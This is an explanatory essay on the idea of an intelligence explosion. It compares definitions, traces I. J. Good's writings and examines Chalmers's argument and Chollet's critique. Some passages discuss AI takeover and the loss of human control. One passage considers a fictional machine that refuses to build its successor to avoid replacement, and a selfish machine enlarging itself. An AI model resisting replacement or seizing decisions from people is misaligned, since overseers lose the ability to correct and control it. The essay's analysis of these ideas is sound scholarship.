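# The definition of the intelligence explosion, from general AI to a singularity and machine decision-making

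## What the term "intelligence explosion" means

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which artificial intelligence (AI) becomes able to design better AI, which then designs still better AI, and machine ability soon far exceeds human ability. The British mathematician I. J. Good introduced the term in 1965. For a long time it was mainly a subject for philosophers and futurists, but it has become a practical one because AI companies now use AI for much of their own research and development (R&D). Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems write most of the code inside these companies, which was not the case even a year earlier.

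People who use the term do not all mean the same thing by it. In Techopedia's *What Does Intelligence Explosion Mean?*, an entry in an online dictionary of technology, the explosion is the eventual result of work on general AI. The entry's writers expect this work to lead to a singularity, where an artificial superintelligence surpasses human cognition. They add an implication, which is that self-replicating aspects of AI "will in some way take over decision-making from human handlers". The definition breaks down into five claims:

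- work on general AI leads to an intelligence explosion;
- the outcome is a singularity;
- a superintelligence surpasses human cognition;
- the AI involved replicates itself; and
- this AI takes over decisions from people.

Each of these could be true while the others are false. A system could outdo people at every intellectual task without copying itself. Computer worms copy themselves but aren't intelligent, and people often hand decisions to mediocre software.

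Techopedia's definition omits two things that most other writers regard as essential. One is the loop in which AI builds better AI, which Techopedia mentions only after the definition, in an explanatory note that credits Good with the idea. The other is speed. The definition refers to "eventual results", which might take a century to arrive, and it would be odd to call so slow a rise in machine ability an explosion.

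### The basic terms

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), means an AI system about as capable as a person across most intellectual tasks. Its opposite is narrow AI, such as a chess program that beats every human player but can do nothing else. Definitions of general AI vary in strictness. AI Impacts' *Glossary of AI Risk Terminology and common AI terms* requires skill across at least the full variety of intellectual tasks that a human being can perform. Techopedia's *Artificial Superintelligence (ASI)* requires only that a system can do "lots of tasks" at roughly human level. The difference matters because AI ability is uneven. A system that is expert in mathematics and programming but struggles with other things people find easy could meet the looser standard and fail the stricter one.

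Superintelligence lies further up the same scale. Philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* provides the usual definition, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all fields. Techopedia adds that such a system would be autonomous and self-aware, but an intelligence explosion does not require self-awareness. It depends on how well a system can design its successor, and a system with no inner life might do that very well.

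Recursive self-improvement is the repeated process in which AI helps to make better AI, which then helps to make still better AI. The word "self" is a little misleading. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) includes systems that build an entirely new successor as well as systems that edit their own files. He also includes cases where people still do almost all of the work, and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that some authors apply the term to any technology that contributes to its own improvement. That would cover almost every technology since the first tools, including computer chips, which engineers use to design better chips. Other authors reserve the term for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement.

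Another way to draw the line is by what improves. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes a three-level scheme by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The lowest level is self-modification, as when a computer virus rewrites its own code without getting better at what it does. The next is "weak" recursive self-improvement, in which a system gets better at its tasks within a fixed method, but by less and less. In the "strong" form, the system gets better at improving itself. Only the strong form could keep an explosion going for long, because the weak form eventually exhausts its fixed method.

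A technological singularity is a supposed point at which technical change becomes too fast or too strange for people to foresee or control. Futurists took the word from mathematics, where it refers more precisely to a moment at which some quantity in a model grows without limit. Suppose a machine's ability doubles in one year, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The times add up to two years (1 + ½ + ¼ + …), so the model predicts infinitely many doublings, and therefore infinite ability, by the end of the second year, which is the date of the mathematical singularity. Ordinary exponential growth never reaches a singularity, because if every doubling takes a year, ability becomes enormous but is still finite on any given date.

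Ord is not sure that anyone working in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. Researchers who use models that predict this typically expect them to stop matching reality before that point, much as a model of exponential population growth fails when food runs short. The models can still describe the earlier period well.

### How the definitions differ

Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI, that compresses years of advances into months or less. Because the acceleration is measured against the time the same advances would otherwise have taken, the definition can be used without an agreed unit of intelligence. It does require an estimate of how fast AI would have advanced without the acceleration, which becomes harder to make as AI contributes more to the ordinary pace of research.

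*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* applies a similar measure more broadly, to decades of scientific, technological and intellectual development taking place in years or months. Fast progress in AI would not necessarily cause this, since clinical trials, for example, might still slow medicine. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology very much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

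Other writers define an intelligence explosion by the level of ability that AI reaches. *Intelligence explosion*, an entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, describes a sufficiently advanced AI rapidly attaining superhuman intellectual ability through recursive self-improvement. The entry gives "technological singularity" as another name for the same event. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, an article for the Future of Life Institute, likewise lists "intelligence explosion", "singularity" and "fast takeoff" as terms for machine intelligence surpassing human intelligence. (A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far above it.) Under this definition, AI's starting level matters because the same burst of progress could carry one system past the human level and leave a weaker one well below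 it.

Other definitions describe the loop of self-improvement itself. LessWrong's *Intelligence explosion*, a wiki entry on a forum for discussion of reasoning and AI, describes an agent that studies the processes behind its own intelligence, improves them and creates a successor that does the same. This repeats until the agents hit some limit, which the entry places far above human intelligence. A later version of the entry defines an explosion as a machine intelligence getting fast, consistent returns, over an extended period, on the work it puts into improving its own cognitive powers. The work need not be research, so a machine that became more capable by seizing computing power across the internet would also qualify. The entry distinguishes a "hard" takeoff from a "soft" one only by how quickly the machine reaches its physical limits.

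In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers and defined an intelligence explosion for them as AI developing more advanced AI, "faster and better than the last time", with capabilities growing exponentially as a result. In their definition, the process sustains itself past a certain point and no longer requires human intervention. Strictly speaking, growth is faster than exponential while each round brings the same proportional gain in less time than the last. The interviewees used "intelligence explosion", "takeoff" and "singularity" in much the same way.

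The most demanding definition is the one that Cunningham and colleagues adopt, in which an intelligence explosion occurs when AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. This is the mathematical singularity under another name. They separate it from two milestones that people often confuse with it:

- R&D automatability, when AI can autonomously make technical improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers, at the same cost; and
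- self-sustaining acceleration, when AI systems are enough to keep progress speeding up with no growth in outside inputs, such as human labour or the computing power used for training.

A company could reach automatability and still employ many researchers, because of regulation or because organisations change slowly. It could also automate all of its research without accelerating it, if each new idea were harder to find than the last. Cunningham and colleagues think Good skipped over this possibility when he wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow from machines that could design better machines.

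Many recent models of an intelligence explosion track computational efficiency instead of intelligence, because nobody has found a good way to measure intelligence. If an AI system can be made to run on half the computing power with the same skill, a company can run twice as many copies on the same chips. Ord therefore suggests that such models describe a "labour explosion", in which the AI workforce grows but its members don't get any smarter. He regards this as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on raising their own intelligence.

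The choice of measure can even decide whether a definition applies. Suppose the tasks an AI system can complete double in length every four months. Task length then grows exponentially, but its logarithm rises in a straight line, and the percentage of questions the system answers correctly on a test levels off as it nears 100. All three measures describe the same progress. Definitions that refer to exponential growth or to infinity therefore depend on the scale in a way that "years of progress in months" does not.

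The table shows which elements each definition contains. It has columns for self-improvement, speed, and the five claims in Techopedia's version.

| Definition | Starts from general AI | Self-improvement loop | Speed | Superintelligence | Singularity | Self-replication | Decisions leave human hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Techopedia | Yes | Only in the explanatory note | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, as an implication |
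| LessWrong (later version) | No | Yes | Fast returns over an extended period | In the strong version | No | No | No |
| EA Forum | No, "sufficiently advanced" AI | Yes | Rapid | Superhuman ability | Yes, as another name | No | No |
| Hastings-Woodhouse | No | Yes | Extremely rapid | Yes | Yes, as another name | No | No |
| Field and colleagues | No | Yes | Exponential | No | No | No | In part: the process no longer needs people |
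| Cunningham and colleagues | No | In their model, not in the wording | Infinite in finite time | Not named | Mathematical sense only | No | No |
| Chan and colleagues | No | Yes | Years into months or less | As a result | No | No | As a risk |

Only Techopedia's definition includes self-replication. Among the other sources, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of Chan and colleagues' paper by the AI governance research institute GovAI, comes closest. It points out that companies can copy AI systems and run them in parallel, so automating AI research could add the equivalent of millions of researchers. But there, people make the copies to get more work done, whereas a self-replicating AI system would copy itself without permission.

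The transfer of decisions to machines is nearly as rare in definitions of the term. Chan and colleagues treat the loss of control over AI as one of the dangers of an explosion, along with an erosion of the checks that states and companies place on one another. Techopedia's entry on superintelligence lists "lack of control" as a possible disadvantage. Loss of control seems better treated as a possible consequence than as part of the definition. If an explosion meant by definition that people had lost control, it would make no sense to ask how they might keep control during one, which is the question that most concerns people who write about policy.

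### Five years of progress in six months

An imagined case shows the differences. In January, an AI company's systems take over most of its research. By the end of June, AI has advanced as far as it would have in five years at the earlier pace, so progress is ten times as fast. Throughout, the company's managers decide which systems to train, read the safety test results, and can halt the work at any time.

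By Chan and colleagues' definition, this is a fairly clear intelligence explosion, because AI drove the acceleration and years of advances took months. People remained in charge, which is good news about the risks but doesn't affect whether the term applies.

Cunningham and colleagues would not call this an intelligence explosion, because progress at ten times the old speed is still finite, and so are the capabilities of the systems that exist in June. It might count as self-sustaining acceleration, depending on whether progress would keep speeding up with the company's staff and computing power held constant. If the company also doubled the size of its data centres in March, the new chips caused some of the acceleration.

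Under the wording that Field and colleagues used, research that would stall without the managers' ideas or judgement still requires human intervention, so it is not an intelligence explosion. If the work would go on just as well without the managers, it may qualify, even if they sign off on it and could stop it at any time. An outside observer might find it hard to tell the two cases apart, because the managers would attend the same meetings and sign the same forms in both.

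LessWrong's definition probably covers the case if the returns were consistent, meaning that gains continued steadily over the six months and each one made the next easier to obtain. It would not cover a single lucky discovery in February that accounted for most of the five years of progress. The entry doesn't specify how long an "extended period" has to be.

Under the EA Forum's and Hastings-Woodhouse's definitions, whether the imagined case counts as an intelligence explosion depends on how capable the systems were in January. Five years of progress could take a system already near the human level well beyond it, but the imagined case includes no such starting point. Techopedia's definition fits worst, because nothing in the story replicates itself and the human handlers still make their own decisions. A strict reader of that definition would have to say that no explosion took place.

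Conversely, suppose that AI improves at a steady, unremarkable pace for thirty years, and that governments and companies gradually leave nearly all their decisions to it. The last part of Techopedia's definition would have come true, but none of the definitions based on speed would apply, because machine intelligence would not have risen suddenly.

Disagreements about whether an intelligence explosion is likely can therefore be smaller than they look. An economist who takes the term to mean infinite growth may call an explosion very improbable, while a policy researcher who takes it to mean years of progress compressed into months warns that one could begin soon. The two might well agree on everything that would happen at the imagined company.

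### Mechanism, process and end state

Zhang and colleagues distinguish three terms. Recursive self-improvement is the mechanism, the intelligence explosion is the process it drives, and the singularity is the hypothesised end state. This is clearer than treating "explosion" and "singularity" as synonyms, and it lets readers accept part of the sequence while doubting the rest.

AI systems could help build their successors without causing an explosion. If each improvement takes more research effort than the last, progress would be somewhat faster than without their help but would not keep accelerating. An explosion could also stop short of a singularity if the systems reach a physical limit, or if people can still follow the changes despite their speed. Superintelligence might also arrive without an explosion, after many decades of steady work by human researchers. The sequence that Zhang and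 colleagues describe is best taken as a guide to the vocabulary, because only evidence can show whether one stage leads to the next.

Here, "intelligence explosion" means a rapid, compounding rise in machine intelligence that occurs because AI systems build better AI systems. "Rapid" means roughly that years of progress take months, the scale Chan and colleagues use. "Compounding" means that each improvement helps bring about the next, so an invention that speeds up research only once does not qualify. Because the cause matters too, it would not be an intelligence explosion if a company made five years of progress in six months purely by hiring far more people and buying far more chips.

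An intelligence explosion in this sense need not start with general AI or end with superintelligence, although one that went on for long enough would presumably produce superintelligence. The definition also doesn't depend on whether AI systems copy themselves or who makes the decisions. The imagined company has had an intelligence explosion if its systems' gains led to further gains, even though its managers were in charge the whole time.

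## How I. J. Good arrived at the idea

Irving John Good was a statistician who broke German codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War and later worked with some of the first electronic computers. His famous statement of the intelligence explosion takes up a few sentences of a long paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Most of the paper concerns how a brain or a machine could store and recall meaning. Alongside the statement, Good refers readers to three of his earlier texts: a book review from 1951, a lecture from 1959 and an essay from 1962. He developed the idea over those fourteen years, and the 1965 paper leaves out at least one important doubt he had raised earlier.

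### The 1951 review and the IBM lecture

In a note to his 1962 essay *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good defines "explosive" as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". He cites the lecture and a page of the 1951 *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society*. In the reference list of his 1965 paper, he identifies that page as his review of a book by D. R. Hartree, a British computing pioneer.

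Hartree had kept an open mind about whether machines would ever think for themselves. Good answered in the review that if future machines could, then machines designed before 1948 presumably could too, given a suitable program and a supply of random numbers. He thought a machine that was nearly human, or perhaps superhuman, could become a modern oracle. He also guessed that a machine would go from being man's intellectual inferior to his superior once it could do its own programming. This is close to the later idea, since a machine that writes its own programs might write better ones, but Good didn't ask what would happen after the machine became superior. He also didn't use the word "explosive" or describe a machine that designs other machines in the review.

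Good raised the idea in a lecture at IBM in December 1958, which the company printed the following June as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). Most of the lecture is about the Perceptron, an artificial neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt hoped would learn to tell shapes apart without precise programming. Good was lukewarm about the machine, and listed its well-chosen name and the publicity among Rosenblatt's main contributions. Near the end, he suggested that once people had designed a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, they could have it design an even better one. "At this point an 'explosion' will clearly occur," he wrote. The problems of science and technology would be "handed over to machines", and people would no longer need to work.

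He thought this could lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. He thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

The date of the lecture shows that Good had already discussed the Perceptron and the intelligence explosion at IBM by the end of 1958, earlier than a common account suggests. The documentary filmmaker James Barrat gives that account in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book *Our Final Invention*. He writes that IBM asked Good to evaluate the Perceptron in 1960 and that the idea of the intelligence explosion originated in talks Good gave two years later.

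The lecture also contains a separate argument for a sudden change. Good thought that a mechanical brain would probably not be very useful until it was near some "critical size". If so, there would be only a short transition between having no very good machine and having a great many exceedingly good ones. This would hold even if people did all the design work, provided that the machines became useful all at once. Good therefore wanted more research on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, because he expected it to lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt.

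The jump in usefulness that Good expected did not happen. AI became useful long before it matched people in all areas, and companies now rely on it to write most of their code while people still direct the research. The transition has been long enough for AI to spread into ordinary work. An explosion could still occur, but it would have to come from the feedback between AI and AI research.

A third idea in the lecture looks more modern than the other two. Good defined learning as an organisation with an aim changing its procedure in the light of experience, in a way that tends to improve it. He called the method it uses to make those changes a procedure of type II. An organisation can also learn at this level, by improving the way it improves, "and so on". This is roughly what Yampolskiy calls strong recursive self-improvement. But Good used the idea to speculate about the layers of the human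 cortex, and did not mention it again when he discussed the intelligence explosion eight pages later.

### The 1962 essay

Four years later Good described the stages in more detail. He thought the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would then cost many times as much, but a "further small percentage increase in cost" would reach the level of a baby Isaac Newton, or better. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a far larger and more economical one.

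At that stage, he wrote, there would "unquestionably" be an explosive development in science. He expected medicine and other pressing fields to advance dramatically from one month to the next, perhaps with human scientists limited to a supporting role. This version describes an explosion of science rather than intelligence. Good judges it by the speed of progress compared with the past, so his version is closer to Chan and colleagues' "years into months" than to definitions based on how intelligent the machines become.

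Good was optimistic about politics. He expected the machines to offer useful political and economic suggestions, and thought they would need to, to make up for the overpopulation and unemployment they caused. He wanted there eventually to be a single machine, controlled by the United Nations. He suggested that if America and Russia built the first two, the machines might meet at a summit conference and decide to connect themselves together, which could lead to world government.

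Good was less sure that machines would get far enough for any of this to happen. He thought there was probably no ceiling to machine intelligence, but he allowed that there might be one. In that case, computers would combine a modest intelligence with an immense memory. They would transform research and trade, translate languages, and write music and poetry at great speed, though most of it would seem uninspired by the standards of gifted people. The main hope of an explosion would then lie with "specially bred men and women". In a note, he considered whether a ceiling might exist because a brain with too many neurons becomes too hard to organise, as a business can, but he found other explanations of human limits more convincing. For instance, the human head may be about as big as it can be without making its owner top-heavy, which is not a limit for machines.

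An editor of the volume added a different doubt at the end of the essay, that some problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to make progress on them. The editor's example, psychical research, was a poor one, but the objection is serious. Good's ceiling concerns whether machines can become intelligent enough to start an explosion, while the editor's objection applies after they have. If designing better machines is one of the intractable problems, the objection also applies to the explosion itself.

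### The argument of 1965, sentence by sentence

The paper that made the idea famous opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Good based the paper on talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963. His argument for an intelligence explosion is three sentences long and appears in the second section.

The first sentence defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This is a stricter standard than Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which only requires exceeding people in nearly all fields. A machine that out-reasoned every physicist but couldn't match a good novelist would not meet Good's definition. The definition doesn't show that anyone can build such a machine, so the rest of the argument depends on someone doing so.

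The second sentence has several steps:

1. Designing machines is one of the intellectual activities.
2. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
3. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.
4. Human intelligence would be left far behind.

The inference from the first step to the second is fairly safe. If people built the first ultraintelligent machine and it is a far better designer, it can probably find improvements they missed, unless the design was already close to the best possible. However, Good treats design as purely intellectual, and needing experiments and new equipment would slow a designer down.

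The third step is much weaker. For an explosion, the process has to repeat, each round has to be reasonably quick, and the gains must not shrink too fast. Good gives no reason to rule out a series in which the second machine is 10% better than the first, the third is 5% better than the second, the next gain is 2.5%, and so on. Every machine in that series designs a better one, as he supposed, yet none is ever much more than a fifth better than the first.

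The fourth step is also odd because, by Good's definition, the first ultraintelligent machine already far surpasses human intelligence before it designs anything. The explosion in the 1965 version therefore takes place entirely above the human level. His earlier versions started lower, with a machine that was "good enough" or one as gifted as the young Newton.

In the third sentence, Good concludes that the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make", as long as it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People could still invent things if they liked, but they wouldn't have to. The proviso is strange because Good expects people to learn how to control the machine from the machine itself. They would have reason to trust its advice only if it were docile enough to be honest, and in that case they would already have a good deal of control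 over it.

Barrat complains that people who quote the passage usually leave out both the proviso and the claim about survival. He is right about the proviso. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), a dated list of quotations from the literature, omits it. Good himself also leaves it out in the conclusions of the 1965 paper, where he repeats that the machine will be the last invention people need make.

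### Double the cost, and a machine that refuses

Good still had to explain how anyone would get from a machine as intelligent as a person to one far more intelligent. He did so while answering B. V. Bowden, who had argued on British television in August 1962 that building a machine with a man's intelligence was pointless because it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that if people could build one, they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost.

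Good offers no calculation for the factor of two, which is a guess. The nearest thing to a justification is his 1962 remark about the size of the head, which suggests that anatomy limits human intelligence and that a machine could keep growing. That makes it plausible that machines can pass the human level, but it doesn't show how much that would cost. The argument needs the factor of two, or some other affordable factor, because the explosion in the 1965 version can't begin at the human level.

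Good also discussed a science fiction story, which he didn't name, in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. He replied that even an egotistical machine could improve itself gradually, "out of all recognition", by acquiring new equipment. He had given much the same answer in the 1962 essay, proposing to let a selfish machine grow larger. The reply works only if the machine regards its improved version as itself. A machine that cares about keeping its present character or aims might object to changing out of all recognition as much as to being replaced.

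This is also where Good comes closest to describing literal self-improvement. His main argument is about machines that design other machines, and a machine that upgrades itself is his fallback in case a machine refuses to design others.

### Forecasts that failed

Good gave dates in all three versions. In the IBM lecture he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½, if it came within the next century at all. Counted from 1958, that range is about 1972 to 1988. In the 1962 essay he guessed 1978, and warned that his expectations might be wrong. In 1965 he thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

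Nobody built the machine by the dates Good forecast. His last forecast was a probability, so one failure doesn't prove that it was unreasonable when he made it, but he was too optimistic each time. He had a much weaker basis for the timing than for the logic of the explosion, and his wrong dates don't refute the logic. They do count against his judgment of how hard the first machine would be to build, which makes the "double the cost" claim harder to trust.

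His technical guesses were better. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to use a very large artificial neural network with many parts working at once, to learn partly through positive and negative reinforcement, and to be very good at using ordinary language. Today's leading AI systems fit that description well, although they don't use the tiny radio transmitters he suggested for connecting artificial neurons.

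### Did Good change his mind?

Barrat reports that Good came to fear the machine he had recommended. Barrat's evidence is a biographical statement Good wrote in 1998, when the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award. Nobody read it aloud at the ceremony, but Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant and friend for about thirty years, gave Barrat a copy after Good's death. In it Good, writing about himself in the third person, quotes the opening line of the 1965 paper and says he now suspects "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thinks international competition makes it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and that "we are lemmings".

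The report looks sound, though it rests on Barrat's transcription of a single private document. The statement accurately quotes two lines from the introduction to the 1965 paper. When Virginia Tech, Good's old university, reissued the paper's opening in 2005, the text still contained the word "survival", but a reprint of an old text is weak evidence of what Good had come to believe.

Barrat overstates the change slightly when he calls it a "U-turn". Good had mentioned extermination in the 1959 lecture. In the 1965 paper he valued an ultraintelligent machine at a million times the worth of the economist John Maynard Keynes, but added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the machine might do that much harm instead. He also considered that the human race might become redundant. He had therefore known about the danger all along, but changed his mind about how likely it was. His view of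 international rivalry changed more. In 1962 he imagined the American and Russian machines resolving it by merging, but by 1998 he saw no way to escape the danger because of it.

### Condorcet and Campbell

Good found it curious that people so seldom made his point outside science fiction. At least one story had come close to it decades earlier. In John W. Campbell's *The Last Evolution* (1932), a thinking machine looks back on the end of humanity. According to Boing Boing's *In 1932, John W. Campbell imagined machines outliving humanity*, people in the story become idle after building machines that work completely independently. When aliens invade, the machines evolve in a single night to out-engineer them, and a human scientist explains that machines can change far faster than life can. Campbell's story therefore already contained rapid change, self-improving machines and the eclipse of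 humanity, and Good turned these ideas into an argument that a reader could check.

Mahendra Prasad (2019), in *Nicolas de Condorcet and the First Intelligence Explosion Hypothesis*, traces the idea back much further, to Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. Condorcet's jury theorem concerns a group voting on whether a statement is true. If each voter judges independently and is right more than half the time, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right about 65% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. Prasad adds a feedback loop from Condorcet's other writings. Better collective judgement leads to better teaching, which makes each person more reliable, and to better medicine, which increases the number of people.

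Condorcet's loop is a forerunner of the feedback in an intelligence explosion, but calling it an intelligence explosion stretches the term. Prasad uses a broad definition, in which accelerating knowledge and technology radically change humanity. The loop runs through schools and hospitals, and no machine designs another. The quantity in the theorem is also a probability, so it levels off as it approaches 1, while an explosion needs something that keeps growing.

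### What later writers added

Good's texts lack several parts of the modern idea. He never called the event a singularity. That name came chiefly from the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, although people had already quoted John von Neumann in the 1950s as using the word in a similar sense. Good's machines also did not replicate themselves. He imagined a great many of them in 1959, but by 1962 he preferred that they join into one. Self-reproducing machines came from separate work by von Neumann, and Techopedia's definition combines them with Good's idea.

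Good partly anticipated the transfer of decisions to machines. He expected them to take over the problems of science and to advise on politics, but the robots in the 1962 essay take orders from people, and the 1965 proviso is about keeping control. Until the 1998 statement, he treated a machine takeover as something to avoid, although Turing had suggested long before that machines might eventually take control.

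The philosopher David Chalmers supplied a premise that Good's argument lacked. In a 2010 paper that Cunningham quotes, Chalmers states that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, which he calls the proportionality thesis. This gives critics a specific claim to dispute, whereas Good had said only that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

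The phrase "recursive self-improvement" appears to be Eliezer Yudkowsky's. Cunningham credits him with it but dates it to a 2007 publication. Yudkowsky (2001) had already used it in the glossary of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, which defines a "seed AI" as one designed for "self-understanding, self-improvement, and recursive self-improvement". The phrase takes as its main case a machine that improves itself, which Good had treated as a fallback.

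Yudkowsky also tied the process to general AI. In the 2007 text that Cunningham quotes, he writes that true recursive self-improvement would appear only after an AI had general intelligence and a significant understanding of its own workings. Good had set a higher threshold in 1965, a machine that far surpassed everyone at everything. Some recent writers set a lower threshold than either. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, also on Cunningham's list, suggested in 2025 that an explosion could begin with AI that could replace the remote research workers at leading AI companies, regardless of its other abilities.

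## From general AI to machines that design better machines

In 2010 David Chalmers rebuilt Good's few sentences as a formal argument, so that anyone who doubted the conclusion would have to say which premise was false. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence:

- AI, which is at least as intelligent as an average person;
- AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent person; and
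- AI++, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

His "AI" is roughly what most people now call general AI, and his AI++ is superintelligence. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

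In Chalmers's argument, "before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers thought the later steps might take only years, but he chose long periods to keep the premises cautious. The argument could therefore succeed without an intelligence explosion, if that term means that years of progress happen in months. If AI+ arrived thirty years after AI, and AI++ thirty years after that, every premise would be true.

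Each line also carries the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, an energy shortage, a legal ban or plain lack of interest. The philosopher Jesse Prinz (2013) objects that this is an important qualification, because it makes the likelihood of AI++ depend on the likelihood of defeaters. Chalmers thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational, meaning that people or AI+ systems might choose not to build the next stage. His conclusion is weaker than a forecast because it only covers what intelligent systems would do if nothing stopped them.

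### From AI to AI+

Chalmers gives two main reasons for the first premise. First, the brain appears to be a machine, and engineers should eventually be able to copy it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it much faster. He thought human-level AI was more likely than not by 2100, but he would have been surprised to see it before about 2040.

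The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't obviously extendible, because getting better at reproducing doesn't produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain neuron by neuron has the same weakness, because a more accurate copy is no more intelligent than the original brain. Machine learning, in which a system acquires its abilities from data, does seem extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer.

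In 2010 it wasn't clear which method of building AI would succeed. The leading AI systems now all come from machine learning, and their developers have improved them year after year, so the second premise seems more likely to be true than it did then.

### The proportionality thesis

The third premise introduces the self-improvement loop. Chalmers calls the first AI+ system AI₁ and its creator, whether human or machine, AI₀. The gap in intelligence between them is δ (delta). AI₁ creates AI₂, AI₂ creates AI₃, and so on, with each system more intelligent than its creator by at least δ. If every system in the series creates the next one, the series eventually reaches AI++.

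Chalmers suggests treating δ as a ratio so that the steps add up to enough to reach AI++. If δ is 1.1, each system is at least 10% more intelligent than the one before. If AI++ means 100 times human intelligence, 49 generations would be enough to reach it from the human level, or seven if δ were 2. No existing scale gives "100 times as intelligent" a clear meaning, so these numbers only illustrate the structure of the argument.

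Most of the steps are true by definition. The exception is the proportionality thesis, which Good's version lacked and which Chalmers calls his most crucial assumption. It is the claim that a system significantly more intelligent than its creator can also design a system significantly more intelligent than any its creator could have designed. This is more demanding than the idea that better designers make better machines, because a system that is 10% more intelligent must be able to design something 10% more intelligent, and the same must hold for the system it designs.

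The thesis could fail in three ways. Intelligence might have a ceiling not far above the human level. Returns might diminish, with each gain in intelligence smaller than the last, a possibility Good did not rule out. Or intelligence might have little to do with skill at designing intelligent systems, just as a brilliant violinist may be bad at making violins.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller increases can approach a limit. Chalmers answers in *The Singularity: A Reply* that McDermott overlooked a definition, which stipulates that every step in the series is at least δ. This is logically correct, but McDermott can accept the definition and still doubt that the later systems in the series will ever exist. Chalmers acknowledges that someone could question whether they will, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his paper concentrated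 on the proportionality thesis.

His evidence for the thesis is thin. He observes that a fairly small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to a large difference in what they designed. Turing designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing important. This supports the idea that small gains in intelligence can have large effects. But Turing's computer wasn't a better designer than Turing, so the example doesn't show that the gains carry over to the next generation of designers.

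A teacher in the audience at one of Chalmers's talks offered a parody that makes the difficulty clearer. In it, a superteacher is someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Most people would reject this argument, because a teacher who is 10% better than another doesn't necessarily produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and because the human brain limits how much any pupil can learn. AI systems may avoid the limit on learning because their designers can change the "brain" itself, but a system that is 10% better at designing AI still won't necessarily produce one that is 10% better than itself.

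The thesis only has to hold for one kind of AI system that people can build, and only for the number of generations needed to reach superintelligence. That makes it much easier to believe, although 49 generations of undiminished gains would still be remarkable for any technology.

### Can intelligence grow in isolation?

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning software library Keras, rejected the whole idea of an intelligence explosion in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quoted and answered it passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

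Chollet mainly argues that a mind is always part of a larger system, which includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture, so improving only the brain will achieve little, just as speeding up a factory's conveyor belt doesn't by itself increase output. He cites children who grow up without human company and can no longer learn to speak. He also argues that if intelligence alone were enough, people with exceptionally high IQs would solve the world's major problems, which they don't. Finally, he thinks that building a superhuman AI takes a whole civilisation, with its books, computers and researchers, and that such an AI would be no more able than a person to build its successor alone.

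If Chollet is right, the proportionality thesis fails because most of the ability to design AI lies outside the designer, so making the designer more intelligent changes that ability very little.

Yudkowsky has a good answer to the point about exceptional people. Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger than other people's or 10,000 times faster. All human brains are similar in size and design, so we can learn little from the modest differences between people about what a very different kind of mind could do. Even the cleverest chimpanzee never built a rocket, but it would have been a mistake to conclude from this that humans couldn't.

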